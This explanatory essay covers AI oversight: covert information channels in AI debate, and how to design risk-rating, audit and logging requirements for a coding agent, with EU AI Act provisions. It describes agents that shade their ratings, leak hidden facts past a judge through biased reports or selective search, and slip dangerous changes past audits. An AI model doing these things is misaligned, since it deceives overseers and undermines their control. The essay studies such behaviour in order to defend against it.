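An agent that never lies can still choose which true statements to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in debate, a method of oversight in which one AI system defends a claim, another challenges it, and a judge with less computing power decides who is right. In one example, the defending system can prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked it to assess. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also come to believe that maintenance was neglected, a belief the system chose to encourage.

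A search problem from the same paper shows how this can happen without any argument. In a version adapted to code, an agent has to find one bug in files from two equally large teams. One team's files contain three bugs and the other's contain one. Any of the four is a correct answer, but a random search finds one from the first team 75 percent of the time, so the answer is a clue about which team has more bugs. An agent that wanted to influence the overseer's view of the teams could search one team's files more often, and a perfect log would accurately record every step of that search.

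Holland and colleagues then analyse a formal version of debate. For each step of a long computation, the defending system reports the probability that the next bit is 1. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge checks only the challenged step. To pass on a hidden yes-or-no fact, the defender adds a small amount Δ to every honest probability if the answer is yes and subtracts Δ if it is no.

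If Δ is small enough, the opponent has no reason to challenge, and the defender's chance of winning hardly changes. Information still accumulates over the computation because the bits are slightly biased. Holland and colleagues prove that this information grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the judge can learn a substantial share of the hidden fact from the record.

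The channel carries very little information. Under the theorems' assumptions, Δ must be below about 0.0004 to guarantee that the defender's chances barely change. By the same formula, the defender would then need several million steps to convey much of a single yes-or-no fact. A short debate over a code change has far too few steps for this particular method to convey much. The bridge example doesn't need such precision, but the theorems don't measure how much a judge would learn from the choice of evidence there.

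The proposed defence lets the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps as well as any single report. A window of 256 steps is long enough to catch the largest shift covered by the original guarantee. An honest defender of a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while a defender that keeps shifting its reports by that much wins less than 1 percent of the time. Catching a shift half as large takes a window four times as long and more checking by the judge. The defence works against reports that keep erring in the same direction, but Holland and colleagues don't claim that it keeps other information out of the transcript.

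## What should a reporting requirement for an AI system specify?

Judging by the models, a company that wants useful risk ratings from its coding agent should decide what it will do with each rating before it designs a form with a scale and required fields. Those decisions determine which levels on the scale are useful and how much the agent gains by skewing its ratings.

### Start from the decisions

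Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes a month, and the company can read a change line by line, give it an ordinary review or run an automated check. In the one-number model, these routines correspond to actions of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which suit the riskiest, middle and safest thirds of changes. With only three routines, a fourth rating level would not change any decision, so the company asks the agent to rate each change "risky", "middling" or "safe".

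The company's staff time limits how many routines it can run and how much work each can require. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could judge most of an AI system's actions if they spent long enough on each one. In practice their time is limited, and how long they can spend on each action determines how subtle a fault they will notice. The post also distinguishes throughput, the number of actions people can review, from latency, the time each review takes to arrive. If the company has enough reviewers but they respond slowly, it could check easily reversed changes after merging them.

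The requirement should also specify what happens after a warning. In Tong's login example, the overseer puts the chance of a bug at 30 percent and would step in only above 34 percent, so the agent expects a warning to achieve nothing and doesn't send one. Suppose instead that every warning puts the change on hold until someone has examined it. Warning about a bug is then worthwhile if the chance that the overseer would want to stop the change is above about 12 percent, however likely the overseer thought a bug was beforehand. At a 50 percent chance, the average gain is 96 per proposal with Tong's numbers.

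### Estimate the bias

The company can estimate the bias by comparing past ratings with outcomes, but reviewers fix many risky changes before merging them, so later incidents don't show how dangerous those changes were at first. The company therefore needs to pick some changes at random from every rating level and examine them thoroughly.

It helps if the agent also states its estimate of s as a number. Suppose the agent's judgement and the audit are each typically off by 0.1. The difference between them is typically off by 0.14, so the average difference has a standard error of 0.02 over 50 audits and 0.01 over 200. With 50 audits, an overseer can distinguish a bias of 0.04 from one of 0.12, but even with 200 they can't reliably distinguish 0.04 from 0.05.

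This average mixes bias with poor calibration, but the company can separate the two by moving a threshold, as described earlier. The company should also check the labels, because an agent may have no reason to inflate a number that doesn't affect review. With the three routines above, an agent with b = 0.04 labels about 37 percent of changes safe and 29 percent risky, instead of a third each. Real improvement in the agent's work would shift the shares in the same direction, and the company can distinguish it from bias only through the audits.

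### Separate facts from judgements

A program, rather than the agent, should record which files a change touches, which tests ran, what they returned and whether the change deletes data, because the agent could leave some of this out. The agent should report only what needs judgement, such as how likely the untested code is to contain a fault.

Some facts about a change can directly determine how it is reviewed. If every change that deletes data gets a line-by-line reading, the agent's rating can't weaken that review. The agent could still avoid the rule by deleting data indirectly, so the program should check what the code does when it runs as well as which files it touches.

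### Fix the response before the ratings arrive

If nobody audits the ratings, b = 0.04, and the other assumptions of the one-number model hold, the company's loss depends on whether reviewers reinterpret the labels.

If they do, they and the agent reach the three-cell equilibrium, with boundaries at 0.173 and 0.507 and a loss of 0.0135. The agent then labels nearly half of all changes safe, and reviewers scrutinize these changes more than the label was meant to prompt.

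Alternatively, a program could assign the routine for each label and never revise it. The agent picks the routine closest to its ideal action, s + b, so the boundaries move from 0.333 and 0.667 to 0.293 and 0.627. They stay there because the program doesn't respond. At each boundary, a strip of changes of width b gets a routine one level too light. With N equally spaced routines, and b below 1/N, the company's loss is

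1/(12N²) + b²(N − 1)/N.

With three routines, the loss is 0.0093 + 0.0011, or 0.0103 after rounding. This amounts to delegation with three permitted actions. When reviewers reinterpret the labels, the second term is b²(N² − 1)/3, which keeps growing as levels are added. With fixed routines it never exceeds b², so the bias no longer keeps the number of useful levels low. A fourth routine would reduce the loss to 0.0064 and be worth adding if it cost less than about 0.0039 per change to run, but the example assumes it costs more.

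The requirement should fix how reviewers respond to each label for a stated period, because reviewers who notice the agent's shading will be tempted to correct for it. Correcting could reduce the loss from 0.0103 to 0.0095 for a while, but the agent would then shade its reports further, and the loss would eventually rise to 0.0135.

Fixed routines also make it unnecessary to determine whether the agent is strategic. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly stated the true value plus their bias. An agent that adds its bias in this way and then converts the number to a label draws the same boundaries between labels as a strategic agent.

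### Decide what audits are for

Audits could in principle keep the same three labels honest, which would reduce the loss to 0.0093. An agent just below a boundary gains 2b/3 by claiming the safer level, or 0.0267 when b = 0.04. Suppose that after an exposed lie the program sends the next ten changes to ordinary review, whatever their ratings. The agent then loses an extra 0.0741 on each. With an assumed discount factor of 0.95, the ten rounds together weigh 7.6, so honesty pays if the audit rate is at least

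0.0267/(0.0741 × 7.6), or about 4.7 percent.

An agent with a positive bias never gains by calling a change riskier than it is, so to deter lies the company only needs to audit changes rated "middling" or "safe", about 31 a month. It should still audit a few "risky" ones to measure the bias and notice if the agent has become overcautious.

| | b = 0.04 | b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if reviewers reinterpret the labels | 0.0135 | 0.0352 |
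| Loss with fixed routines and no audits | 0.0103 | 0.0189 |
| Loss with fixed routines and honest labels | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |
| Audit rate needed for honest labels | 4.7% | 14% |
| Audits per 1,000 changes | 31 | 94 |

All these figures follow from assumed values. The audit figures also assume that the agent cares about later rounds and that an audit reveals s exactly, both of which are doubtful. If the agent doesn't care about later rounds, a developer could penalise exposed lies in training instead. At the same audit rate, the penalty would have to be at least 0.57.

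Imprecise audits are a bigger obstacle. An audit that is typically off by 0.1 can't show that the agent shaded a single rating by 0.04. But the company could treat a report as false when the agent calls a change safe and the audit puts it in the riskiest third, since honest errors would rarely be that large. This rule deters gross lies but not mild shading.

When the bias is small, perfect honesty would improve on fixed routines by only 0.0011 per change, so the company should use audits mainly to measure the bias and catch gross errors. If the average over many audits shows more shading than the company can accept, the company can replace the agent or ask the developer to retrain it.

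### Record more than anyone reads

The company should keep the full log, the number behind each label and any reasoning trace, but people need to read them only after an incident, during an audit or when a reviewer has a question. A comment on the forum post about oversight budgets describes reviewing an AI system's proposed change this way, with the agent's full record available. The comment adds that people may need to review suspicious code before the agent runs it, even in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the code from other systems. The requirement should therefore specify which records someone has to read before the agent may continue.

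The record should also cover what the overseers do. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record overrides and use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring. In the running example, frequent overrides of "safe" ratings would suggest a positive bias, although reviewers can override only the ratings they look at.

The company should keep these records for longer than faults usually take to appear. If it deletes a rating after six months and a fault appears after a year, nobody can use the fault to show that the rating was false.

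### When the bias is larger, the harm permanent or the aims hidden

With a bias of 0.12, labels that reviewers reinterpret can convey only two levels, divided at 0.26. If a company keeps three labels and lets reviewers adjust to them, the extra label adds no information. The system still uses all three levels when reviewers follow fixed routines. Audits are also worth more at this higher bias, because tripling the bias triples the required audit rate but makes the loss from shading nine times as large.

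The company needs an additional routine to prevent irreversible harm. Suppose, as before, that the most dangerous 1 percent of changes do permanent damage unless the action is below 0.03. Even the line-by-line reading, an action of 1/6, would not prevent that damage. The company could add a hold, an action of 0, which stops the change until a senior engineer approves it. An agent with b = 0.04 would choose the hold for the worst 4.3 percent of changes, which include the most dangerous 1 percent, and the ordinary loss would fall from 0.0103 to 0.0094.

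With b = 0.12, the agent would never choose the hold, because the line-by-line reading is closer to what it wants even for the worst change. The company could fix this by making the next routine much lighter, at 0.26 or above, but only with a good estimate of b. It is safer to trigger the hold from recorded facts, such as a command that deletes customer data. An audit after the merge would come too late for these changes.

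An agent that hides its aims is harder to plan for. If an agent rates every change safe, the company's loss is 0.194 under fixed routines, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the ratings. The company would soon detect this agent from its ratings, since an honest agent would rate only a third of changes safe. A more careful agent would keep the usual share of each rating and rate only a few dangerous changes safe. With an audit rate of 4.7 percent, it would have an even chance of getting 14 such changes through before an audit caught one.

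Rauba and colleagues distinguish an agent's hidden actions from hidden information about what kind of agent it is. Better monitoring and rewards tied to outcomes help with hidden actions, while hidden information calls for screening and stronger evaluation. For the coding agent, screening means testing it before deployment on tasks that include changes as important as the real ones. After deployment, the company should have someone other than the agent check every high-stakes change. These checks should continue even if the agent has a clean record on small changes, since an agent with hidden aims might have kept that record clean on purpose.

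### What European law fixes

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A coding agent working on ordinary company software would probably fall outside that class, but the requirements still show how specifically a general law defines what must be reported.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and 2 August 2027 for the Annex I systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according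 to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, three articles contain the duties closest to a reporting requirement. *Article 12* covers the system's log, *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 26* covers organisations that use a system (which the Act calls deployers).

| Article | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
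|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring operation | Which events to log and in how much detail, for most systems |
| 26, duties of deployers | Deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months, assign competent overseers and monitor the system | How often anyone reads the logs, and how many cases to audit |
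| 14, human oversight | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Rating levels, cut-offs and the response to each rating |

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A program can record all of these facts without relying on the system's judgement. Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

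The Act sets no rating scale, which makes sense because it covers systems with very different uses. The standards and the Commission's planned guidelines on these articles may add detail. Many existing systems will be exempt, since the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

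Fixed routines are compatible with Article 14, which requires that overseers can disregard or override an output in any particular case, if the program sets the default and a reviewer can still stop a change. A general habit of discounting a label undermines the fixed response, because the agent can learn to compensate for it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough to meet Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next. The coding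 agent's company needs the same details, because a "risky" rating is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it.

The Act separately requires companies to report to governments. For example, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. For systems under its jurisdiction, the EU's AI Office can demand explanations, appoint independent auditors and fine companies for misleading answers. In these cases the company is the informed party, but it may unknowingly pass on false information if its own agents have misled it.

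### What companies do in practice

The OpenHands toolkit fixes the rating levels. Meta's RADAR also fixes the cut-offs for accepting a change automatically, which makes it the closest of the practices described earlier to the design above.

The published figures on monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly measure volume. For example, people at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 flagged ones. A flag rate alone doesn't show how much misbehaviour occurs, because it also depends on the monitor's cut-off.

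If people chose those 50 transcripts at random, each flagged transcript would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read. At that rate, the penalty needed to deter false "safe" ratings in the example would be about 53, on a scale where the loss from treating the most dangerous change as perfectly safe is 1. A company would do better to read the most alarming transcripts, but these can't show what the monitor misses. It could reserve ten of the 50 for a random sample of all transcripts, including unflagged ones. After a year, it would have read 520 randomly sampled transcripts. If none contained a missed problem, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.6 percent of all transcripts did.

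A requirement should also specify what happens when monitoring is off, as OpenAI's trace monitoring was during the Hugging Face attack. A simple rule would be that an agent can't start work until its monitor is on and must stop if the monitor fails.

### Objections to using the theory

The bias b may be too hard to measure accurately enough for these formulas, since it may vary between kinds of change and between versions of the model. This is a serious problem for any scheme that sets its boundaries according to b. Fixed routines need much less information because they use equal thirds whatever the bias, and their loss rises gradually from 0.0103 at b = 0.04 to 0.0189 at b = 0.12. The company needs only a rough estimate of b to decide how much to spend on audits, and 50 audits after each model update would usually be enough for that. However, the bias can be large for one kind of change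 even when the average is small, so the company should estimate it separately for the changes that could do the most harm.

An agent that knows the published cut-offs can aim just above them, but the calculations above already assume this, and with three fixed routines and b = 0.04 it adds only 0.0011 to the loss. Keeping the cut-offs secret would give limited protection, because an agent trained on the results of past reviews could learn roughly where they are. Secrecy could also discourage warnings in Tong's example, where the agent sends one only if it expects the overseer to act on it. The company should therefore publish the scale and the response to each level, but keep secret which changes it will audit. The greater danger is that the agent manipulates the recorded facts, for instance by splitting a large change into small ones that each avoid a hold, so reviewers should sometimes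 look at a whole series of changes together.

A third objection is that training an agent to be honest could achieve more than any reporting format. This is probably right for an agent with hidden aims, since no choice of levels makes such an agent safe to rely on. For a mildly biased agent, the benefit depends on what the company can do with honest reports. If the company has only three review routines, perfect honesty reduces the loss by just 0.0011 per change, because most of the remaining loss comes from applying the same routine to a third of all changes. If the company could tailor the review to each change, an honest agent would bring the loss close to zero.

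Developers also need evidence about which reports were true to use in training. The forum post on oversight budgets suggests that, if larger models learn more from each example, developers may do best with far fewer training judgements, each made much more carefully. Thorough audits of randomly chosen reports could provide such judgements. Most companies that use a coding agent can't retrain it and have to rely on the developer's claim that it is honest. They can check that claim by auditing its reports on the work they give it.
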